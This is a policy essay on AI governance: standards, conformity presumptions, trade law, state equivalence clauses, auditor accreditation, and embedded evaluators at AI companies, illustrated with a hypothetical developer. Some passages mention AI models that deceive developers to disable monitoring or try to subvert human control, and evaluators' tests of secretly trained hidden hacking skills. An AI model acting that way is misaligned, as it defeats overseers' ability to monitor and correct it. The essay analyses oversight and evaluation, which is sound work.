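The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes the reference to the standard. The Commission can refuse to publish it, or publish it with a restriction that excludes a weak clause. A standard can therefore be finished, on sale and technically excellent without giving anyone who follows it a presumption of conformity.

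European harmonised standards normally have an annex that matches their clauses to articles of the law. This annex is a crosswalk and can have the same weaknesses as the crosswalks NIST lists, but the Commission has checked the standard and accepted the legal consequences. The annex also limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements it covers, so a company that follows a standard on quality management is not presumed to meet a requirement on training data.

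ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It isn't a European standard that the Commission requested, and the *Official Journal* doesn't list it under the Act. CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as a European standard, but it would still need to meet the Commission's request. That would be difficult because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and risk criteria, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the organisation's objectives are.

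This is why JTC 21 wrote a separate draft standard, prEN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act. It is built around Article 17, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a written strategy for complying with the law, procedures for designing and testing the system, a way to monitor it after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of the same subjects, but a company certified to it may have designed its procedures for its own purposes rather than a regulator's.

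Suppose Larch uses Larch 2 to build a program that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that it trains its staff, controls its documents and audits itself, and it can reuse most of that work. It would still need to add, for example, a procedure for telling a national authority that the program had rejected every applicant over 50. Once the *Official Journal* lists the finished standard, following it would create a presumption that Larch complies with Article 17. An authority could still inspect the program and find a violation, but it would have to identify the failure. Without the standard, Larch would have to explain how its own arrangements met each part of the article.

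For some systems, following a standard also changes who has to check them. A company that provides a high-risk biometric system can assess it internally if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. If it hasn't, or if they don't exist, a government-approved outside body must assess the system. Most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, need only an internal assessment either way. Larch could therefore sell its hiring program with a full presumption of conformity and no outside audit.

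The standards are late. In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286, on 30 October 2025, and none of the requested standards appears to have reached the *Official Journal* yet. The EU has postponed the duties that depend on them. The date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

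Even with the extra time, if CEN and CENELEC finished a standard at the end of 2026 and the Commission took six months to check it, Larch would have only about five months to adapt its hiring program before the first deadline. It could start from the draft, but the final text might change. If the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption. This would be quicker, but standards bodies and companies would have less control over the text.

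### The Code of Practice has less legal weight

None of this helps much with Larch 2 itself, because the 2023 request covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for these models too, but until one exists, Larch can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance.

Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but it doesn't create a presumption of compliance and, by the Code's own terms, isn't conclusive evidence. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the Code adequate, so a company that follows it is using a method the regulator has already accepted in general. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show that its own methods are adequate.

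The difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose Larch followed the Code's chapter on safety, and the Commission later decided that Larch's tests for large-scale manipulation were too weak. If Larch had instead followed a harmonised standard covering those tests, it could rely on the presumption, and the Commission would have to rebut it. With only the Code, Larch could cite the chapter as strong evidence but would have to argue that its tests met the legal duty. An American company's compliance with a NIST document has even less weight, because the Commission can consider it as evidence but no article gives it a special status.

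### International standards in trade law

Trade law constrains governments when they write the rules that companies must follow. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis if that standard exists or is about to be finished. A technical regulation is a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or how it is made. Members don't have to use a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, such as health, safety or national security. The agreement's examples of why a standard might not work are climate, geography and fundamental technological problems.

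Under Article 2.5, if a government's regulation pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with the relevant international standards, the WTO presumes that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This gives the regulation some protection against challenges from other governments, but it doesn't help Larch prove anything to a regulator.

In the best-known case on Article 2.4, Peru challenged a European Communities regulation that reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species. The international food standard let sellers call other species sardines if they added a description, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a regulation can't be based on a standard it contradicts. It also held that the complaining country had to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate, which Peru did.

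A similar complaint about the AI Act would be harder to win. If the United States argued that the EU should have based its quality management rules (Article 17) on ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to show that the standard could achieve the EU's objectives. The EU would reply that a company can be certified to the standard while deciding for itself how much risk to the public is acceptable. That reply seems strong for Article 17 but weaker for definitions or record-keeping, where an international standard might meet the EU's objectives just as well. The AI RMF would be a poor basis for a complaint because a single American agency wrote it, and WTO bodies look for standards from organisations open to all WTO members.

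The agreement's coverage of the AI market is also uncertain. It applies to goods, while services fall under a separate treaty with looser rules on technical standards. A toy containing a language model is clearly a good, but Larch sells access to a model on its own servers, which looks much more like a service. Only governments can bring complaints, so Larch would have to persuade one to act for it. Even if that government won, it might wait a long time for a result, because the losing side can block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

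Under Article 2.7 of the agreement, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's regulations as equivalent, even when the rules differ, if they are satisfied that the foreign regulations achieve the objectives of their own. A government must seriously consider acceptance, but the decision remains its own. California's clause gives the state similar discretion, since the state may designate a federal standard but doesn't have to.

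### The dispute over "substantially equivalent"

None of the three laws defines the phrase on which the state clauses depend. Companies want to know in advance what will count. Larch might spend a year building an incident system around a federal standard, and New York might then decide that the standard falls slightly short. As Morrison Foerster notes, the clauses leave state officials broad discretion. California and New York must also revoke a designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, and neither law gives developers a fixed period to adjust.

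The industry has also pursued predictability more simply, by having states copy each other. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Illinois lawmakers, urged by industry lobbyists, were trying to set a "de facto" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have effectively done so, although they still differ on audits, whistleblowers and which agencies are in charge. Identical duties make three state laws cheaper to comply with, but Larch would still have to send three reports.

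The opposite worry is that a weak federal standard could replace a stronger state duty. Suppose a federal rule had the same 72-hour deadline as New York's but applied only to incidents that caused death, injury or large losses. It would leave out an incident in which a model deceived its developer to disable monitoring but had not yet hurt anyone. The rule would cover three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the states list, but it shouldn't count as substantially equivalent, because the missing kind is the one most likely to give officials a warning before a disaster.

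Defenders of the clauses can point to several safeguards. The state, not the developer or the federal government, decides what qualifies. In California and New York, a bad designation would affect only incident reporting. New York would still get a copy of every report that the federal standard required, and a developer that ignored the federal standard would be breaking state law. These are good replies, but New York would have no report to copy if the federal standard didn't require one for the incident.

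The replies are less convincing for Illinois, where a designation has a wider effect. State officials may also not be entirely free to refuse one. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A state that feared losing that funding might interpret "substantially" generously. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and it can't have if no state has made a designation, but the pressure is a reason to make the decision easy to check.

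An agency could do this by publishing a typed crosswalk with each designation. For every state duty that the federal standard replaces, the agency would classify the federal duty as equal, broader, narrower or only overlapping, and explain why. It could accept small differences in forms and deadlines, such as a deadline of 80 hours instead of 72, but refuse a standard that left out a whole kind of incident. Companies would see how the agency had applied the test, which would help them predict its next decision. A guaranteed transition period after a revocation, for example six months, would address most of their other complaint with little harm to the public.

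The clauses may also affect whether federal law overrides the state laws. It can do so expressly, when Congress says so, or by implication, when the two conflict or Congress has left no room for state law. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses weaken the case for implied override, because a developer can satisfy the state by following the federal rule. KPMG considers it unclear whether they reduce the risk of override. They probably help most against the argument that a company can't obey both state and federal law. They wouldn't help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

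Congress doesn't seem close to overriding stronger state laws through its main frontier AI proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. If one passed, developers would have federal and state duties at the same time, so the equivalence clauses, which let meeting one rule count as meeting another, would matter more.

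A federal law wouldn't necessarily give the states something to designate, however. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could be a more demanding check than a yearly audit. But Illinois requires an independent third party, and it is unclear whether a federal official would count as one. Unless Congress required an audit that matched Illinois's, Larch would have to keep paying for its own.

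## Whether an audit in one country can be accepted in another

The audit that Larch buys in Illinois might also interest an official in Brussels or Tokyo. But it would save work only if she relied on an auditor she has never met, who worked under another country's law. Makers of ordinary products deal with this problem through a chain of organisations that vouch for each other.

Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell an electric kettle in Australia. A Korean laboratory tests the kettle against an international safety standard, which limits things like how hot the handle may get. Korea's accreditation body has already checked that the laboratory can do this test properly. That body and its Australian counterpart have agreed to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own, and accreditors from other countries regularly inspect both bodies. The Australian regulator can therefore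 accept the test report without checking the laboratory itself.

Accepting an audit from another country depends on a requirement, an assessor that checks against it, an accreditor that approves the assessor, and mutual recognition between accreditors. ISO and IEC have a separate standard for each kind of assessor.

| Standard | Who follows it | What they issue | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI |
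|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Test report | An evaluator that runs hacking exercises |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspection report, often based on professional judgement | Experts who examine a developer's security on site |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Product certificate | A certifier of one version of a model, if one existed |
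| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certificate for an organisation | A certifier of AI management systems |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to 17021-1 | The same certificate | The same certifier |

Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Their recognition agreements developed under two associations, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers, which have been merging. These agreements bind only the accreditors, so a regulator can still refuse a foreign report unless its own law or a treaty requires it to accept one. Article 39 of the AI Act allows for such treaties by letting the EU authorise assessment bodies from countries with which it has an agreement. But the article covers high-risk systems, such as Larch's hiring program, not general-purpose models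 like Larch 2.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

The certificate covers only how Larch manages its AI work, so it is not direct evidence of whether Larch 2 can hack into a bank or help someone make a pathogen. But an official who accepted it could reasonably skip her questions about document control and spend that time examining the model.

She should read the certificate's scope first, because Larch could certify the division that sells customer service tools and leave out the laboratory that trains its frontier models. She should also check the date. Management system certificates normally run for three years, with smaller annual audits in between. A certificate from January 2026 would therefore still be valid when Larch 2 came out in March 2027, although no auditor had looked at how Larch tested it.

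ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers should calculate the length of an audit. Certificates from different countries should therefore represent more similar amounts of work, but the standard does not change which clauses auditors check.

The weakest link in the accreditation chain for frontier AI is the written requirement. Product certifiers need one that a product can pass or fail, and no standards body has published one for how much help a model may give with biological weapons. Testing laboratories don't need a pass mark, because ISO/IEC 17025 covers running a stated method competently and reporting the result with its uncertainty. For a model like Larch 2, the most realistic first use of the chain seems to be an accredited test report that each government interprets for itself.

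### Who could accredit an evaluator of biological or cyber risk?

An accreditor has to send somebody who can judge an evaluator's work. For an evaluator of biological risk, that person would need to understand both virology and language models, hold a security clearance, and not work for the evaluator or one of its rivals. There can't be many such people, and most of them probably work for evaluators, AI companies or governments.

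Britain's national accreditor and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies, set up the AIQI Consortium to encourage international cooperation on AI. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has joined it. The consortium's aims, such as promoting "Safe and Ethical AI", are too broad for an accreditor to use in judging a laboratory.

For cyber risk, a government body with its own experts could accredit the auditors. NIST already accredits private laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 to test encryption products, and the American and Canadian governments jointly run the scheme that validates the results. A similar programme for hacking evaluations could borrow experts from AISI in Britain or CAISSI in the United States, although CAISSI's small budget and lack of a permanent leader make it a doubtful partner for now. There is no comparable scheme for biological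 risk.

An accreditor could also test the evaluators. It could prepare ten models, secretly train five of them to have a dangerous hacking skill that appears only with the right prompts, and ask each evaluator to find out which models have it. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at least eight right about one time in 18 and at least nine right about one time in 93, so nine would be a sensible pass mark. This test would reveal more about an evaluator than its procedures manual, but it wouldn't cover competence in biology, so the accreditor would need a second exercise with harmless substitutes for the dangerous material.

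Accreditation normally applies to listed methods. This suits AI models less well than products such as kettles, because an evaluator that changes its elicitation technique every month would always be working partly outside its list. Accreditors sometimes grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits, and frontier evaluators would need one.

Mutual recognition would be the hardest link to build for classified tests, because foreign accreditors couldn't inspect the work. Governments have faced this problem with security certificates for products such as firewalls. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and many European countries accept each other's certificates, but generally only at the lower levels of scrutiny, and a government can make an exception for national security. Recognition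 of AI evaluations would probably follow the same pattern. Japan might accept a British report on ordinary hacking exercises, but no government would accept a foreign report on weapons without seeing the evidence.

### When the model changes next month

The laboratory's report on the kettle remains useful because the factory makes the same kettle for years. Larch may update Larch 2 every month.

Suppose a January audit of Larch's model has three findings. Without safeguards, the model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. The filters stop 999 of 1,000 malicious requests. Larch sells no model until a named manager has read the test results and signed a form. In February, Larch trains the model further on programming tasks. The 40% figure is now out of date and probably too low. The finding about the filters may no longer hold, because the new model might phrase dangerous answers in ways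 the filters miss. The finding about the manager still holds, and it gives a reader some reason to think that Larch tested the February version before selling it.

Findings about a company's procedures therefore stay valid longer than findings about a model, and they may also matter more. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It adds that some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses the model internally, long before release. An auditor who examines only the released model would miss these risks.

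A finding about procedures still can't show that the February model is safe. To address this, each report could specify which changes end its validity. For example, Larch could rerun a fixed set of 400 exercises after every update, and the January result would lapse if the score moved by more than seven points. For a score near 50%, chance alone would cause a movement that large about one time in 20. The set would have to stay secret, because otherwise Larch could train the model to keep the score steady.

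### Illinois's audit duty

Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, a company must hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether Larch has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. In practice, this means Larch must have a framework covering ten listed subjects, follow it, publish the required summaries and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. Deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the audit doesn't cover them. One of the ten subjects is how Larch incorporates national and international standards into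 its framework. If Larch wrote there that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor would have to check that claim.

The law is fairly strict about money: neither Larch nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and Larch can't make payment depend on the result. The rules on competence are looser. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The law doesn't name an accreditor or list the standards, and no generally accepted ones exist for frontier AI safety. Two auditors could therefore interpret this duty quite differently, and the attorney general might be the first to object.

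Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what Larch has published, but Larch can forbid them to copy documents and require them to read on its premises. Their report must cover any material deviations, Larch's internal controls, the audit's method and the auditors' conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larch publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state also receives the redacted copy, and Larch can still redact the report when officials ask for access to it. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

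A foreign official could use the section on internal controls, which would describe the same company she deals with. The auditor's main conclusion would be less useful to her, since it would concern compliance with Illinois law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun working with outside evaluators before 2028. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require redactions. It is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity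 nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Company | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto |
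| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
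| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

The terms differ in ways that affect what readers can learn. Apollo can't publish what it hears from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain these limits as essential to the pilot.

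The fullest account of the conditions is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and OpenAI decides on every request for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings. Transluce will document these arrangements using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for evaluators' working conditions.

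That falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, as Mowshowitz points out. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements and thinks all four organisations are good choices. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the restrictions on access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

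### Could a foreign regulator rely on these reports?

The first big report under Anthropic's new approach shows the difficulty. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

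METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, and the report lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

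Suppose an official in Brussels is deciding how soon Anthropic should repeat its risk assessment. If progress that used to take 12 months now takes six, she might ask for a new assessment every six months. But the same progress would take about nine months at METR's lower figure for the speedup, and four at its higher one. She can't narrow that range because the evidence she would need is redacted. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

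Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator could reasonably give that report more weight.

A foreign regulator can use any of these reports as a reason to ask questions, but using one in place of its own check is harder to justify. Nobody has accredited the evaluators for this work, so the regulator can judge them only by their reputation. The company also agreed to the scope, which may not match what the regulator's law requires. The AI Act, for example, requires an assessment of a model's systemic risks, and a study of how fast a company's research is moving would cover only part of that.

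The redactions would be the easiest of these problems to solve, at least in Europe. Anthropic wants to keep its secrets from competitors, and the European Commission does not compete with it. The Commission could use its legal power to request the unredacted report, which its officials would have to keep confidential. AISI has no such power and would depend on the company's goodwill. Developers could also agree in advance that evaluators will write a confidential annex for regulators. OpenAI already allows something similar for its own board committee.

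### Two proposals for a common scheme

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and others, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. At level 1, auditors work for a limited time with limited access, much as outside testers often do today. Each higher level gives them more access and rules out more ways a company could mislead them. Level 4 is continuous verification meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between governments that don't trust each other.

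The levels would help countries recognize each other's audits because they describe how much an audit could have found. Japan could accept a level 1 report from Britain about a model's scores on harmless exercises, but ask for level 3 before accepting that a developer had no hidden, more dangerous model. An auditor who graded its own work would be tempted to claim too high a level, so the levels need an accreditor too.

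*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards. Developers that chose to take part would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign an auditor to each audit. A developer such as Larch would then pay for its audit without choosing the auditor, which would remove the auditor's main reason to please the developer.

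The fees are opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor might leave. Congress could fix this by making participation a condition of federal contracts. The federal government's role is a harder problem for foreign acceptance. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect more partisan influence on American agencies, now that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the agencies' independence. They answer that private auditors would make the technical judgements while the government oversaw them. But the government would still choose which auditors to accredit. A European regulator would want foreign accreditors to inspect the clearinghouse, as they inspect the bodies that accredit laboratories that test kettles.

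The two proposals fit together fairly well. The clearinghouse could accredit an auditor for a given subject up to a given level, such as cyber risk up to level 2, and a foreign government could recognise that accreditation without accepting everything else the clearinghouse did.

### Cost, capture, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. METR's study took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Four studies of that size each year at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take about 660 person-weeks, or 14 people working full time. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI wants $13 million to pay 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person each year. At that rough rate, all 24 studies would cost under $7 million a year, a little over $1 million for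 each company. That is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers. The same bill could bankrupt a start-up, which is a good reason to keep a revenue threshold like Illinois's.

Capture, where auditors come to serve the companies they audit, is harder to dismiss. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies' money. METR and Transluce avoid this by refusing payment, but auditors can have other ties to companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire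 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's work there looks a lot like contract work.

Gyges is right about the access, and personal integrity wouldn't fix that problem, but a law could. Illinois requires a developer to let its auditor see the necessary material, so Larch couldn't end an awkward audit by cancelling a pass, although it could hire a different auditor the following year. If a clearinghouse assigned auditors, Larch couldn't do that either. The social ties would remain for some years, because most of the people who understand frontier models trained or worked together. Rules on recusal and waiting periods between jobs would help, and the headings of OpenAI's protocols suggest that its agreements include some.

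Companies also argue that auditors could leak their secrets or publish details that help criminals. Having auditors read documents on the company's premises addresses most of these concerns, and accountants and bank examiners have handled sensitive material for decades. But on-site access leaves foreign readers unable to check the auditors' conclusions unless their governments can see the evidence too.

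A shortage of auditors may be the biggest limit on any scheme. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), described a substantial gap between the supply of experts in responsible AI and the demand for them, and recorded calls for accrediting auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated in mid-2026 that the 2028 start gave people about a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law needs. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but still young. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that would benefit from more audits, are both AVERI donors, so both have an interest in seeing the field grow.

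Accreditation could make the shortage worse at first by keeping out small groups that can't manage the paperwork. A sensible first step would be disclosure, as Transluce is doing with AEF-1, with every evaluator describing its access, funding and redactions in the same form. Accreditors could then begin with one narrow method, such as running a fixed set of hacking exercises on open-weight models, which foreign inspectors can examine in full. If two or three countries accepted each other's reports on these exercises, each would need fewer people to repeat them and could move some to the biological tests, which nobody has enough people to run.

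## Which document should serve as the common reference

Even a test report that several countries accept has to fit into each country's own framework, so people will keep making crosswalks. Mapping every pair of ten frameworks takes 45 crosswalks (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If one of the ten serves as a common reference, or hub, mapping the others to it takes nine. At 91 hours per crosswalk, the earlier estimate for comparing the AI RMF with the controls of ISO/IEC 42001, using a hub reduces the work from about 4,100 hours to about 820. Adding an eleventh framework would then take one new crosswalk instead of ten.

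A hub also reduces upkeep, but half of the remaining work comes from revisions to the hub itself. Suppose each owner revises its framework once in three years. Without a hub, every revision affects nine crosswalks, which makes 90 updates. With a hub, revisions of the other nine frameworks require nine updates and the hub's own revision requires another nine, or 18 in total. If the hub's owner revised it every year, the total would double to 36.

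However, comparing frameworks through a hub hides any distinction the hub's text doesn't make. Illinois requires Larch to hire an independent auditor, while a hospital that buys from Larch might accept a review by Larch's own experts. A mapper would match both demands to Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF, which accepts either kind of assessor. Someone who compared the two demands through the AI RMF might then think the hospital's review satisfied Illinois, which is the usual danger of joining crosswalks. Requirements missing from the hub are lost altogether. The Japanese guidelines cover fair competition and the AI RMF doesn't, so if a Brazilian framework had an identical requirement, neither crosswalk to the AI RMF would reveal the match.

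The hub's owner also gains influence. When NIST renumbers an item, mappers in nine other places have to update their crosswalks. Other governments have a reason to use the hub's terms in their own frameworks, as Singapore did when it took parts of AI Verify almost word for word from NIST.

### Five candidates

A hub document for frontier AI should have a place for Larch's evaluations of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. People should be able to read it for free and influence it, and its text should stay the same long enough to make the mapping worthwhile. Governments other than the owner's should be willing to use it, and outsiders should be able to check a company's claim to have followed it.

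| Candidate | Frontier risks | Openness | Stability | Legitimacy abroad | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | General outcomes, plus a generative AI profile | Free; anyone can comment | Under revision | One country's agency | No certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards | Very little | Sold; national bodies vote | High | Broad; includes the US and China | Certification |
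| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The best of the five | Free; the EU controls it | In use since 2025; tied to a changing state of the art | One jurisdiction's law | The Commission can demand evidence |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Open questions about risk | Free, with public answers | New version after 15 months | G7 and OECD | Companies vouch for themselves |
| Neutral taxonomy | Depends on its source texts | Usually free | Depends on its maintainer | No government behind it | Nothing to comply with |

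People already use the AI RMF as a common reference, which is an advantage. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, used its four functions to compare ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments about AI risk. The functions are broad enough to cover almost any document, from a diplomatic statement to a software checklist. This makes the AI RMF a convenient index, but it also means that a match reveals little. Its main weakness is political. The White House has told NIST which subjects to remove, and a foreign ministry that built its crosswalks on the AI RMF would have to follow those changes.

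ISO/IEC 42001 is better protected against this because no single government can rewrite it. However, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, where some participants described ISO's processes as relatively inaccessible to civil society and small organisations. For Larch 2, coverage is a bigger problem than access, because a test of whether the model can break into a bank and a test of whether it translates menus properly would both go under the single control on verification and validation.

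The Code's safety chapter covers almost everything Larch would want to record, but outsiders may disagree about what it requires. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, examines only one commitment. That commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The study interprets the wording, related law and purpose of these duties, then turns them into a checklist. A mapper could use that checklist but would need similar ones for the other commitments.

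### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023 and led to a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, built a voluntary questionnaire around the code. The first version had 39 questions, according to Brookings. Version 2.0, from May 2026, combines tick boxes with written answers under seven themes, such as risk evaluation, incident management and labelling AI-generated content. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025.

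A questionnaire has some merit as the common reference because it doesn't require governments to agree on rules. Larch can describe the same hacking evaluation whether it ran the test for AISI, the Commission or itself, and readers can compare its answer with those of other companies. The OECD (2026) aligned the questions with several risk management systems for this reason.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), a mapping by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. It reports that 80% of the HAIP questions refer to requirements that the AI Act or the Code covers, and that 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the total, have strong or partial alignment. Ségerie and Salter recommend that companies reuse evidence prepared for the EU in their HAIP reports, but they don't measure how much of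 the Code a HAIP report would satisfy. It could be very little, since Larch could truthfully tick a box for testing dangerous capabilities and add a paragraph without giving a score.

Nobody outside the company has to check the answers, either. According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation reports every year and attests that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing on the OECD's website is not an endorsement or a certificate. HAIP is therefore a good place to publish a summary of the evidence, but an official would need the evidence itself.

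### Taxonomies that belong to no government

Another option is to map every framework to a separate set of categories rather than to another framework. Vinod Dhiman, a technical programme manager, tried this for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (August 2026). Dhiman extracted roles, risk concepts, controls and evidence requirements from the official texts, added material from comparisons by academics and practitioners, and matched the results across the three documents. The resulting structure has five layers, which separate, for example, a text's purpose from the evidence it requires, and eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. Each control is linked to the clause, subcategory or article it came from.

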